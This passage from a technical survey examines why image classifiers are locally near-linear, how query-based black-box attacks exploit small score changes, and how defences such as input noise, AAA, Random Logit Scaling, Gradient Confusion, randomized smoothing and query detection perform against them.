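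| Bubeck and colleagues | One hidden layer | Less than exponential in d; for ReLU, also well above d | The gradient is nearly constant, so one step succeeds |
| Bartlett and colleagues | ReLU, fixed depth | Narrowest layer above a power of the logarithm of the widest | The gradient is nearly constant, so one step succeeds |
| Montanari and Wu | Fixed depth, most activation functions | Any width that grows without limit | The output is nearly linear along the gradient, so one step succeeds |

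The assumption of fixed depth matters, because Bartlett and colleagues also prove that if the depth grows as a large enough power of d, a random ReLU network computes an almost constant function, which rules out adversarial examples. They don't know how sensitivity changes at depths in between.

The conditions for ReLU networks also fail at realistic sizes. With the unspecified constants set to 1 and d = 150,528, the theorem by Bubeck and colleagues requires both more than 21 million hidden units and fewer than about 40,000, which is impossible. The proof for deeper networks requires every layer to be wider than a logarithm raised to a power equal to 240 times the number of hidden layers, which is far wider than any real network. The theorem for smooth units has much milder conditions.

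Experiments support the conclusion for small networks. Bubeck and colleagues tested random networks with one hidden layer, using steps of up to 20 times the gradient. Once d and k were both above 50, a step changed the sign of the output in every sample. The same happened with up to six hidden layers, although deeper networks had to be larger. So the effect probably doesn't require the enormous widths that the proofs assume.

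### From random to trained networks

Training makes the weights depend on each other and on the data, so random signs may no longer cancel as the proofs require. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear. Montanari and Wu mention a proof that trained two-layer ReLU networks are vulnerable, but it allows at most √d training examples, where d is the input dimension. For a large photograph, that limit is 388 examples.

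Daniely and Schacham tested the predicted distance to an adversarial example on trained networks. They scaled handwritten digits to length √784, trained networks of depth 2 to 8 to tell odd digits from even ones, and attacked 1,000 images by gradient descent. The theory predicts distances of about 1, and most adversarial examples were a few units away. This supports the scaling, but an attack that takes many steps can't show that the gradient was constant.

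In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) found that gradient lengths differed strikingly between training and test images. They suggest that away from the training data, networks may revert to gradients like those they had before training. This is another reason to think that some of the theory carries over, since an attacker usually starts from an image that the network has not trained on.

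### Measured curvature

*Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) compared an ordinary ResNet-18 with the same network after adversarial fine-tuning, a few extra rounds of training on adversarial examples. The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 images each network still classified correctly when an attack could change every colour value by up to 4/255.

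| Network | One-step sign attack | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Fine-tuned | 61.0% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

If the margin between two classes were exactly linear, the one-step attack would be optimal and further steps would gain nothing. On the ordinary network, however, the extra steps succeeded on almost all of the images where one step had failed. The first gradient therefore does not reliably give the best direction over the whole budget, which corresponds to an l2 length of 0.87. Some of the gap between one step and many may come from the loss, whose gradient mixes all the wrong classes. On the fine-tuned network, twenty steps did only slightly better than one.

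They also measured the Hessian of the loss by comparing gradients at nearby points. Only a few of its 3,072 eigenvalues, which give the curvature along perpendicular directions, were large. Fine-tuning greatly reduced the curvature. In the ordinary network, the direction of greatest curvature had an average cosine of 0.43 with the gradient, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions.

This concentration favours random attacks. If one eigenvalue ν dominated, the curvature along the gradient would be at least 0.43²·ν, or 0.18ν, which is more than 500 times the average over random directions, ν/3,072. An attacker who has the weights and takes one long step along the gradient therefore faces much more curvature than a black-box attacker who takes small random steps, at least until the random steps add up to a well-aligned perturbation.

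Part of this curvature comes from the loss function, not the network. If the margin is linear with gradient w and the loss is the usual logistic function of the margin, the gradient of the loss is a multiple of w and its Hessian is a multiple of w·wᵀ. The direction of greatest curvature therefore coincides with the gradient, even though the margin has no curvature. After fine-tuning, the measured cosine rose from 0.43 to 0.90, as one would expect if the network became more linear and the loss function caused a larger share of the remaining curvature.

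### The local linearity error

The same problem affects the measure in Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*. They define the local linearity error as the largest gap between the loss ℓ and its first-order prediction within the budget:

γ = max over v of |ℓ(x + v) − ℓ(x) − v·∇ℓ(x)|

For networks trained on CIFAR-10 against PGD attacks with a budget of 8/255, γ depended on the number of attack steps used in training. It was about 10 with one or two steps and about 0.1 with four or more.

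An exactly linear margin can also produce an error of 10. Suppose the margin falls from 10 to −10 across the budget. The logistic loss rises from almost zero to 10, but it is so flat at the start that its gradient there predicts a rise of only 0.0009. So a large γ does not prove that the network itself is nonlinear. Qin and colleagues' plot of a loss surface with a large error is better evidence of nonlinearity in the network, because the surface looks convoluted.

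Qin and colleagues show that, for standard losses and under reasonable approximations, a small γ also limits the change in loss that the gradient predicts. Training a network to have a small γ therefore makes its loss flat as well as linear.

They used γ as a training penalty, which made one CIFAR-10 network more linear and reduced how much accuracy it lost when the attack got stronger. Its accuracy fell from 54.2% under a weak attack to 51.1% under their strongest one, while the same architecture with ordinary adversarial training fell from 56.8% to 48.8%.

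### When training destroys linearity

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, use a measure that depends less on the loss function. They add uniform random noise to an image and compute the cosine between the loss gradients at the original and noisy images. With two classes and a linear margin, this cosine is exactly 1 for any loss, because the loss changes only the gradient's length.

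In one experiment, a ResNet-18 was adversarially trained on one-step sign attacks with a budget of 8/255. Noise within this budget has a length of about 1.0 on CIFAR-10. For more than 20 passes through the data, the cosine stayed high, and the average loss under PGD was at most 5% higher than under the one-step attack. Then, within a single pass, the cosine fell from 0.95 to 0.05. Accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to zero, while accuracy under the one-step attack rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

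Andriushchenko and Flammarion call this catastrophic overfitting. The network is trained only on adversarial images from one-step attacks, so it can lower its training loss by making the gradient those attacks use misleading, even though other adversarial examples remain within the perturbation budget. They found that even a single convolutional filter can make a network highly nonlinear in this way.

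Depending on how it was trained, the same architecture can be nearly linear or have almost unrelated gradients at points a distance of 1 apart. ReLUs and skip connections allow a stable gradient but do not guarantee one. Ordinary training never rewards misleading gradients, which may be one reason a network's gradients stay useful to an attacker.

The length of the training perturbations matters too. Earlier work had delayed the collapse by starting each one-step attack from a random point, and attributed the benefit to more varied training images. Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed that the random start also shortens the average perturbation. When they reduced the step from 8/255 to 7/255, with no randomness and with training stopped early, accuracy under PGD was 45.4%, compared with 45.6% with the random start and 36.4% with the full step. The first-order prediction is more accurate over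 shorter distances, so the one-step attack still approximated the worst perturbation well.

To prevent the collapse, they added a penalty that keeps the two gradients aligned. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) instead penalises the gap between the adversarial loss and its first-order prediction.

### Linear networks can be robust

Goodfellow and colleagues blamed adversarial examples on networks being too linear, while Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that more linear networks are harder to fool. Both can be right, because linearity alone doesn't determine how far an image is from the decision boundary. If the margin f is linear with gradient g, that distance is f(x)/‖g‖, so the boundary can be far away when the gradient is small.

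The table compares two exactly linear models with d = 150,528. The last row gives the smallest number of probes that an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient needs to expect to succeed with a perturbation of length 4.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 10 | 2 |
| Gradient length | 50 | 1 |
| Adversarial distance | 0.2 | 2 |
| Alignment needed | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Probes needed | 380 | 37,600 |

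Model A is more confident than Model B but easier to attack. Its adversarial distance is a tenth of Model B's, and because the number of probes grows with the square of the required alignment, the attacker needs only a hundredth as many probes. Multiplying all of Model B's logits by ten would raise its margin to 20 but also make its gradient ten times longer, so its adversarial distance would stay at 2.

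Curvature can shorten the distance further. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues derive a bound for a loss that is approximately quadratic near the image. Let c be the increase in loss that changes the label, g the gradient of the loss and ν the greatest upward curvature. Then

r* ≥ (‖g‖/ν)·(√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1)

The bound is exact if the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature. With c = 1 and ‖g‖ = 1, it approaches 1 as the curvature ν goes to 0, and falls to 0.5 when ν = 4 and 0.25 when ν = 24. It falls because the loss gets steeper on the way to the boundary, so a smaller perturbation is enough to reach it.

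To test whether low curvature causes robustness, they trained networks with a curvature penalty instead of adversarial examples. Under PGD with a budget of 8/255, a ResNet-18 trained this way had 36.3% accuracy, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training and 0.0% for ordinary training. The penalty improved robustness, but the experiment doesn't isolate curvature as the cause. For a linear margin with gradient w, the curvature of the logistic loss is proportional to ‖w‖², so the penalty can also shrink the gradient.

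*Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes a way to build networks with limited curvature. If no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, the curvature of the whole network is at most the sum of one bound per layer. Penalising this sum during training can enlarge the radius around an input within which the label is guaranteed not to change.

### Gradient length and image size

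Simon-Gabriel and colleagues explain why gradients tend to be large enough to make networks vulnerable. Standard initialisation gives the weights of a unit that receives all d pixels a typical size of 1/√d, which keeps the unit's output at about the same size whatever the number of inputs. The effect of a sign attack on the unit therefore grows with √d, not d as Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted.

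Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the √d growth for almost all standard feedforward architectures before training. In their experiments, it persisted after both ordinary and adversarial training, but weakened and eventually disappeared with stronger regularisation. They also found that continuing to train after the training loss stops falling can improve accuracy a little, but makes the gradients much larger.

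Larger images help an attacker who has the weights more than one who doesn't. In the single-unit example, the l2 length of the gradient stays the same as d grows, and that length limits how much random probes and isotropic noise can change the unit's output with a fixed change per pixel. Fawzi and colleagues call resistance to random noise in high dimensions a "blessing of dimensionality".

### Other explanations for short adversarial distances

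Linearity lets an attacker add up weak signals, but it doesn't explain why training leaves the boundary so close to the images. Tanay and Griffin, in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), start from the fact that images fill only a thin sheet of the input space. A boundary can separate the classes correctly on this sheet and still be tilted so far that it lies close to the sheet.

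For example, suppose images have two coordinates, with one class at x₁ = 1, the other at x₁ = −1, and x₂ equal to zero for every training image. The scores x₁ and x₁ + 10·x₂ give all these images the same margin. But the second score has a gradient of length √101, so the adversarial distance falls from 1 to about 0.1. The training data place no limit on the weight of x₂. Consistent with this, Tanay and Griffin find strong adversarial examples when regularisation is weak.

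They present tilting as an alternative to the linear explanation and point out that some linear classifiers have no adversarial examples. But for a black-box attack the two explanations are compatible, since tilting makes the gradient long and linearity makes it easy to follow. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt, which would explain why robust networks have shorter gradients.

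Photographs vary least in their high frequencies, so a strongly tilted boundary should have most of its gradient there, and low-frequency noise should be less effective than ordinary noise. But Guo and colleagues found that low-frequency noise was more effective on ResNet-50. CLIP fits the prediction better, because its gradient is strong at middle and high frequencies.

Another explanation, which Montanari and Wu attribute to work from 2019, is that the data contain fragile features, which are patterns that help predict the class but that a tiny perturbation can change. An ordinary network learns them because they reduce its training error. Networks trained on similar data would learn similar fragile features, which could explain why perturbations transfer between networks and why a surrogate's gradient is a useful prior. The random-network theorems can't explain transfer, because one network's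 random weights are unrelated to another's. Montanari and Wu note that fragile features are compatible with approximate linearity.

One explanation, concentration of measure, attributes networks' vulnerability to small changes to the geometry of high-dimensional space. If images were spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere and two classes each covered a substantial share of it, most images would lie close to the boundary between them, whatever the classifier. Daniely and Schacham object that people classify images without this weakness, so the interesting cases are those where a robust classifier exists. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues add that real photographs are far from evenly spread, and that neighbouring pixels become more alike as resolution increases.

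Even where concentration applies, it shows only that adversarial examples exist. The boundary could be close to every image but so folded that an attacker couldn't infer its direction from the score near the image. Montanari and Wu similarly point out that concentration doesn't explain why the one-step attack succeeds. An attacker who relies on a few thousand small changes in the score needs the boundary to be close and the gradient to point towards it.

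## Defences that hide the gradient or distort the scores

Random attacks measure tiny changes in the score, so a defender should be able to stop them by obscuring those changes. Defences are therefore a useful test of the linear explanation. That explanation also predicts how much noise the defender needs, because the noise has to be large compared with the change that a probe produces.

### What noise costs the attacker

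Suppose a service adds independent random noise with standard deviation σ to every score it returns. On a linear margin, a probe of length s in a random direction typically changes the margin by s·‖g‖/√d. The attacker measures this change by subtracting one noisy score from another, so the error has a standard deviation of √2·σ. Repeating both queries n times and averaging the answers reduces the error to σ·√(2/n). The error equals the signal when n reaches

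R = 2σ²d/(s²‖g‖²)

In the running example, d = 150,528, and the margin and the gradient's length are both 1. If the noise is 1% of the margin, a probe of length 1 needs about 30 repeats, and a probe of length 0.1 needs about 3,000. For a probe of length 10, R is 0.3, so one measurement is enough.

The attacker doesn't need to repeat measurements, because a noisy measurement in a new direction improves the gradient estimate more than a second measurement in an old one. If the attacker makes K measurements and uses n of them on each direction, the squared alignment of the estimate with the true gradient is about K/(d·(n + R)), as long as K is far below d. This is largest when n = 1. The attacker then needs 1 + R times as many measurements as without noise, compared with 2R times as many when measuring each direction R times.

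On an exactly linear margin, noise would be a useless defence, since the attacker could lengthen the probes until R was negligible. Curvature of the score surface prevents this. Suppose the curvature along a random direction has a typical size κ and a random sign, so that bending adds an error of about κs²/2. The best probe length satisfies s² = 2√2·σ/κ, and at that length the total squared error, relative to the squared signal, is

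√2·σ·κ·d/‖g‖²

With noise of 1% and κ = 1/d, as in the theory of random networks, this is 0.014, and the defence achieves nothing. With κ = 0.1, it is 213, and the attacker needs more than two hundred times as many measurements. The number of measurements needed to attack a noisy service therefore depends on how far the score stays close to linear.

### Gradient masking

A defender can also remove the small changes altogether. Gradient masking makes the local gradient useless to an attacker, but the same adversarial examples still fool the model.

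Rounding the scores is a simple way to do this. Suppose a service reports the margin in steps of 0.01. In the running example, a probe of length 1 changes the margin by about 0.0026, so the reported value usually stays the same. But a probe of length 10 changes it by about 0.026. The rounding then acts like noise with a standard deviation of about 0.003, which is small compared with the change.

Saturation has a similar effect. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves every label unchanged, but it pushes the top probability so close to 1 that the software may round it to exactly 1. The attacker then sees no change in the scores until the image is almost at the decision boundary. Non-smooth preprocessing changes the input instead. If the service rounds each colour value to one of a few levels, the rounding removes a small probe before it reaches the network, but a larger one still gets through.

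Against these defences, an attacker can still try options such as longer probes, a label-only attack or a gradient computed on a surrogate. Training can also mask gradients, as happened when a network in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiment overfitted to one-step attacks.

In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that several published defences seemed strong because of what they called obfuscated gradients, and that attackers could get around these defences. The same year, Uesato and colleagues used gradient-free attacks to show that testing a defence with weak attacks can make it look much stronger than it is. Chen, Huang and colleagues write in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (2022) that the discovery of obfuscated gradients led researchers to add black-box attacks to their tests of defences.

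Many newer defences leave the adversarial examples in place and are designed only to stop attackers who rely on scores. Chen and colleagues justify this narrower goal by arguing that real attackers usually see only a model's outputs.

### Random noise on the input

The simplest of these defences adds fresh Gaussian noise to every image before classifying it. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021) reported that even a small amount neutralises most query-based attacks with almost no loss of accuracy. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) argues that this result overestimates the defence's effect, because an attacker can respond with larger probes.

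The formula for R shows why. Let ν be the standard deviation of the defender's noise on each colour value, and μ the standard deviation of the attacker's probe. On a linear margin, the defender's noise changes the score by about ν·‖g‖, and the probe has length μ√d. Substituting these into the formula gives

R = 2(ν/μ)²

The dimension and the gradient's length cancel, so R depends only on the ratio of the two noise levels. With ν = 0.02 and μ = 0.001, R is 800. Raising μ to 0.01 reduces it to 8. For the paired probes that NES uses, R is a quarter as large, because the two ends of a pair are twice as far apart.

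Qin and colleagues found the same dependence on the ratio. When ν and μ were both 0.01, NES succeeded on almost all CIFAR-10 images. NES failed more often when the probes became too long, as the curvature argument predicts. On ImageNet, raising μ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased its failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%. For Inception v3, these values of μ correspond to probes about 5 and 26 long, so the score still gives a useful slope at more than thirty times the typical adversarial distance.

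They also tested averaging the scores from repeated queries. With ν = 0.02, μ = 0.001 and 10,000 queries per ImageNet image, NES failed on 76.2% of images without repeats and on 78.1% with ten repeats. This fits the calculation that trying new directions helps more than repeating queries. Averaging did help Square Attack, cutting its failure rate from 35.3% to 17.1%. One possible reason is that Square Attack compares each score with the lowest so far, so it can get stuck after one score is low by chance, and averaging makes such scores rarer.

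The table gives success rates on ResNet-50, calculated from the failure rates that Qin and colleagues report. They tuned the probe size and the number of repeats for each attack. The perturbation budget was 0.05 under l-infinity, except for SimBA, which had a budget of 5 under l2. The query limit was 10,000. The noise level was 0.02 for the ordinary network and 0.05 for the adversarially trained one.

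| | No defence | Input noise | Adversarial training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without attack | 74.9% | 73.0% | 61.6% | 58.2% |
| NES success | 100% | 75.5% | 27.6% | 13.6% |
| Bandit success | 98.0% | 46.4% | 58.4% | 19.0% |
| SignHunter success | 97.0% | 68.6% | 71.1% | 36.8% |
| Square Attack success | 100% | 89.9% | 84.1% | 61.4% |
| SimBA success | 71.9% | 38.8% | 34.9% | 4.7% |

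Noise with ν = 0.02 has a length of nearly 8 on these images, about fifty times the typical adversarial distance. Yet it lowers the network's accuracy by only two percentage points, for the same reason that noise without feedback is a weak attack.

Qin and colleagues' theorems are weaker than the experiments. One assumes that the score has a limited slope and gives an upper bound on how slowly the attack converges, which grows with ν/μ. A larger upper bound allows a slower attack but doesn't prove that the attack is slower. Another gives an upper bound on the chance that the noise reverses the sign of a measured change. On a linear margin with Gaussian probes, we can calculate this chance exactly:

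P(wrong sign) = arctan(√2·ν/μ)/π

It is 30% when ν = μ and 48% when ν is ten times μ, close to the 50% of a coin toss.

Their theorem on averaging has a term that remains no matter how many times the attacker repeats a query, and they conclude that averaging can help only a little. That term contains the cube of the smoothness constant L, so it is zero when the margin is linear. The limit therefore comes from the margin's curvature, and noise alone does not impose it.

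### Scores that slope the wrong way

Chen and colleagues' defence, called AAA, changes the scores after the network has computed them and adds no randomness. It divides the possible margins into intervals of width 6, measured in logits, and reverses the slope inside each one. If the true margin l lies in an interval with midpoint c, the linear version aims to return

c − (l − c)

For example, a true margin of 5 lies in the interval from 0 to 6, so the service reflects it about the midpoint, 3, and returns 1. If the attacker finds a change that lowers the true margin to 4, the returned margin rises to 2, and the attacker rejects the change. The returned margin is lowest when the true margin is just below 6, so a greedy search gets trapped there. To escape, it would have to cross almost the whole interval in one step.

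The service leaves the predicted class unchanged, apart from negligible numerical effects. AAA also adjusts the logits to improve calibration. In a well-calibrated network, predictions made with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. The calibration error in the next table is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Chen and colleagues attacked a WideResNet-28 on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The attack rows show the share of images that the network still classified correctly after 2,500 queries per image.

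| | No defence | Adversarial training | Input noise | AAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without attack | 94.8% | 87.0% | 91.1% | 94.8% |
| Accuracy under Square Attack | 0.1% | 67.4% | 49.2% | 80.6% |
| Accuracy under SignHunter | 0.0% | 66.8% | 47.8% | 76.7% |
| Accuracy under NES | 12.2% | 81.0% | 68.2% | 86.0% |
| Accuracy under bandit attack | 41.0% | 76.3% | 41.7% | 78.4% |
| Calibration error | 3.5% | 11.0% | 6.3% | 2.5% |

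These results are strong evidence that the attacks follow small changes in the score, because AAA changes only the scores and leaves the network and its adversarial examples the same.

Square Attack's first queries are full-size random patterns, which can fool a network without any feedback, and AAA's false scores can't prevent that. On an ImageNet network defended by AAA, with a budget of 4/255, the attack reduced accuracy from 77.2% to 63.1% in the first 100 queries and only slightly further, to 62.5%, after 2,500. When Chen and colleagues limited the perturbation on CIFAR-10 to an l2 length of 0.5, a random pattern seldom worked by itself, and accuracy under AAA stayed at 92.6%, compared with 18.8% without a defence.

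AAA is also weaker against attacks that use a surrogate model. QueryNet, which trains surrogates on the target's outputs, reduced accuracy under AAA to 49.6%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the defence doesn't stop transfer or label-only attacks, because it leaves the decision boundary almost unchanged.

The linear version hides little from an attacker who knows about it. Apart from the calibration adjustment, each returned margin corresponds to a single true margin, so the reversal discards no information. In Chen and colleagues' own test with 100 queries, searching in the opposite direction reduced accuracy from 81.4% to 57.3%. They therefore designed a version based on a sine curve, which kept accuracy above 76% in the same test.

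A hundred queries is a small allowance for an adaptive attacker. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) allowed 10,000 and used an attack that accounts for the misleading slopes. The attack succeeded on 81.4% of images against the sine version of AAA on a ResNet-18, compared with 45.8% for the ordinary Square Attack. Successful attacks averaged 2,946 queries instead of 115, so AAA still greatly increased the number of queries needed.

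Chen and colleagues respond to such tests by arguing that a real attacker doesn't know which defence is in place and would need extra queries to find out. That argument holds only while the defence stays secret. *Dashed Line Defense*, by Fu and colleagues, is a more recent plug-in defence designed specifically to counter adaptive attackers.

### Random Logit Scaling

Dashtbani and colleagues propose a defence of their own, which multiplies all the logits by a new random number m for every query. If classes i and j have probabilities pᵢ and pⱼ, the returned probabilities have the ratio

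(pᵢ/pⱼ)^m

Since m is positive, the order of the classes never changes. With two classes at 70% and 30%, the service reports 60% for the top class when m = 0.5 and 98.6% when m = 5. An attacker can't easily tell whether a lower score came from a better image or a smaller m.

The defence draws m uniformly from either 0.5 to 10 or 0.5 to 1,000. Without a defence, Square Attack and SignHunter succeeded on every image tested on ResNet-50, and NES on 99.3%. With the narrow range, the success rates fell to 59.6% for Square Attack, 24.5% for SignHunter and 57.8% for NES. With the wide range, they fell further, to 48.5%, 21.4% and 56.9%.

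The successful Square attacks under the wide range averaged 14 queries, compared with 74 without a defence. This suggests that the first few patterns succeed on almost half of the images and that the search makes little progress afterwards. Under an l2 budget of 5, Square Attack's success rate on the same network fell from 98.5% to 12.3%.

NES succeeded on more than half of the images, which is more than the noise calculation predicts. For the narrow range, the standard deviation of m is about 52% of its mean. If we treat this as ordinary noise on the margin, even a probe of length 10 in the running example would need about 800 repeats, so NES should hardly work at all. Full-size random perturbations can explain some of the successes, but NES probably also receives some useful signal.

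With the wide range, the defence mostly saturates the scores. About 99% of the draws exceed 10, and multiplying the logits by such a large number usually pushes the top probability almost to 1, so honest users learn little more than the predicted label. This saturation also shows in the calibration error. A network that always reported 100% confidence would have a calibration error equal to its error rate, which is 4.47% for the ResNet-18 in these tests. The measured calibration error is 4.48%, compared with 2.68% without the defence and about 4.0% with the narrow range.

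Such a defence also gives limited protection, because an attacker can ignore the scores and use a label-only attack, which the defence doesn't affect. Dashtbani and colleagues accept this limitation, but point out that label-only attacks typically need thousands of queries, while score-based attacks need dozens.

Averaging weakens the defence but doesn't remove it. On ResNet-18, Square Attack's success rate against the narrow range rose from 40.5% with one query per image to 55.5% when the attacker averaged ten. On a different sample of images, averaging 100 answers gave 74.1%. Input noise with ν = 0.01 was a much weaker defence, and the attack's success rate was 82.7% when averaging ten answers and 97.0% when averaging 25. Attackers can respond to a random scale in other ways besides averaging, so these figures are a lower bound on what an informed attacker can achieve.

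### Gradient Confusion

Javeri and colleagues propose a deterministic defence called Gradient Confusion. Averaging the answers to repeated queries can't undo it, because the same image always gets the same answer. For each query, the service uses the network's weights to compute how every logit depends on every pixel. It then looks for probabilities that would lead an attacker to infer a gradient pointing away from the true one. It keeps the predicted class the same and limits how much the probabilities can change.

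The next table shows success rates on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with at most 1,000 queries. The l-infinity budget was 0.05 and the l2 budget was 1. The BruSLe attack changes only a few pixels.

| Attack | No defence | Input noise | Random Logit Scaling | AAA (sine) | Gradient Confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, l-infinity | 99.4% | 80.5% | 47.3% | 43.4% | 30.7% |
| SignHunter, l-infinity | 99.0% | 66.5% | 21.1% | 32.1% | 14.5% |
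| Bandit, l-infinity | 98.0% | 41.5% | 25.1% | 38.1% | 28.1% |
| Square, l2 | 87.8% | 24.9% | 12.8% | 9.8% | 4.2% |
| Bandit, l2 | 82.7% | 11.6% | 4.2% | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| BruSLe, few pixels | 79.8% | 82.9% | 51.8% | 66.8% | 38.6% |

On an ImageNet ResNet-50, Gradient Confusion reduced the success rate of the l-infinity bandit attack from 87.1% to 35.7%, slightly better than AAA's 37.9%. AAA was more effective on the vision transformer ViT-B/16. It reduced Square Attack's l-infinity success rate from 97.9% to 26.7%, compared with 33.8% for Gradient Confusion, and reduced SignHunter's success rate to 15.1%, compared with 21.4%.

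Javeri and colleagues attribute the protection to the angle between the true gradient and the one implied by the scores. During Square attacks on ten CIFAR-10 images, the average angle stayed at about 25 to 28 degrees, which seems too small to explain the results. On a linear margin, following a gradient that is off by an angle θ multiplies the number of queries by about 1/cos²θ, which is 1.3 for 28 degrees. Square Attack averaged 112 queries without a defence, so it should still have succeeded on most images within 1,000 queries. It succeeded on only 31%, and the successful attacks took only 11 queries on average. AAA settled at a smaller angle, about 8 to 10 degrees, and also stopped more than half of the attacks.

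Something other than a steady error in direction must be trapping the search. With AAA, the false low points in the score are an obvious possible cause. With Gradient Confusion, the optimiser may return noticeably different probabilities for two nearby images, which would act like noise that averaging repeated queries can't remove. The method's derivation doesn't account for this variation, because it relies on the returned logits changing with the image in the same way as the original ones. Javeri and colleagues say that the angles don't establish the cause.

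Their theorems do not settle the question either. They assume that both the true and the false scores have limited slopes and, for one result, limited curvature as well. One theorem, for a service that returns the true score with probability p, again gives only an upper bound on the attacker's convergence. Javeri and colleagues recommend p = 0, where the rearranged bound is infinite and so gives no information about the attack.

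The other theorem can guarantee that a random search makes mistakes, because it gives a lower bound on the chance of a wrong sign. When the service always returns false scores, this bound is θ/π minus a curvature correction that grows in proportion to d. For d = 150,528, an angle of 50 degrees and a probe scale of 0.001, the bound is positive only if the two ratios of smoothness constant to gradient length add up to less than about 0.005. For the invented value of 0.1 used earlier, the theorem would guarantee nothing.

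The adaptive tests on ViT-B/16 are not very demanding. Averaging succeeded 24.0% of the time and the attack designed for AAA succeeded 30.1% of the time, both below the 33.8% of the ordinary l-infinity Square Attack, although the adaptive tests may have used a different budget. Averaging ten identical answers wastes nine queries, and neither attack targets the way this defence sets its scores. How well Gradient Confusion would resist an attack built for it is unknown.

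Gradient Confusion also affects honest users more than the other defences do. For each of 1,000 ImageNet images, Javeri and colleagues added up the absolute changes in all the class probabilities. The average total was 0.58 for Gradient Confusion, 0.33 for Random Logit Scaling, 0.28 for AAA and 0.11 for input noise. Gradient Confusion therefore moves an average of 29 percentage points of probability from some classes to others. Its total exceeds the limit of 0.5 set in the optimisation, presumably because the defence rescales the probabilities afterwards. The extra computation adds about 15% to the time per query.

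### Changing the classifier itself

Adversarial training moves the decision boundary further from the images, so it helps against every kind of attack, including label-only and transfer attacks. However, it lowers accuracy on ordinary images much more. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, this accuracy fell from 94.8% to 87.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.1% to 66.3% on one of the ImageNet networks. The protection also depends on the type of perturbation used in training. The CIFAR-10 network had been trained against l-infinity perturbations, and a Square Attack with an l2 budget of 2.5 cut its accuracy to 25.2%. Adding AAA to the same network raised this to 73.7%.

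Randomized smoothing changes the classifier to return the most common answer over many noisy copies of the image, and guarantees that this answer stays the same within some radius of the image. Qin and colleagues object that the method is slow and that the combined answer can give an attacker a more accurate estimate of the gradient.

Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, analyse the simpler case in which the classifier adds Gaussian noise once and returns whatever label it gets. If the noise has standard deviation σ on each coordinate and the attacker may move the image by an l2 length of α, the probability of any outcome can change by at most

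2Φ(α/(2σ)) − 1

This holds for every network and in any dimension, with no assumption about linearity. If α = σ, the attacker can raise the error rate by at most 38 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, Pinot and colleagues report models that are more than 82% accurate without an attack and have a guaranteed accuracy of 45% against perturbations of length 0.5.

The formula distinguishes noise that only slows a search from noise that makes the classifier robust. Qin and colleagues used defence noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. At an adversarial distance of 0.15, the bound is then 99.98 percentage points, which guarantees practically nothing. Lowering the bound to 38 points at that distance would require a standard deviation of 0.15, or 38 brightness levels. An ordinary network would lose much of its accuracy under that much noise, so defenders first train the network on noisy images.

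### Detecting similar queries

A service can also look for the attack instead of disguising its answers. Qin and colleagues describe two systems that compare each query with earlier ones, because an attacker's queries resemble each other far more than ordinary users' queries do. A related system, AdvMind, is designed to infer the attacker's goal.

Local linearity helps explain why the queries are so similar. An attacker who estimates a gradient has to stay within the distance over which the slope is useful. On a 224 by 224 image, an NES probe lies only about 0.4 from the image it tests. By comparison, two unrelated photographs are about 137 apart if their colour values have a standard deviation of 0.25. Even Square Attack, with an l-infinity budget of 0.05, keeps all its queries within about 19 of the original.

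Noise and detection can therefore work well together. An attacker who makes the probes ten times longer to overcome noise still sends images at a distance of only about 4 from the original, and one who repeats queries becomes easier to spot. Dashtbani and colleagues also note that the extra queries needed to average out their random scale make an attacker easier to detect.

The main drawback of detection is the memory it needs. Qin and colleagues note that an attacker can leave long intervals between queries, which forces the service to store and search a long history. A strict detector may also block honest users who send near-duplicates, such as successive frames of a video. Detection does not protect against a transfer attack that computes its perturbation elsewhere and sends the target a single image.
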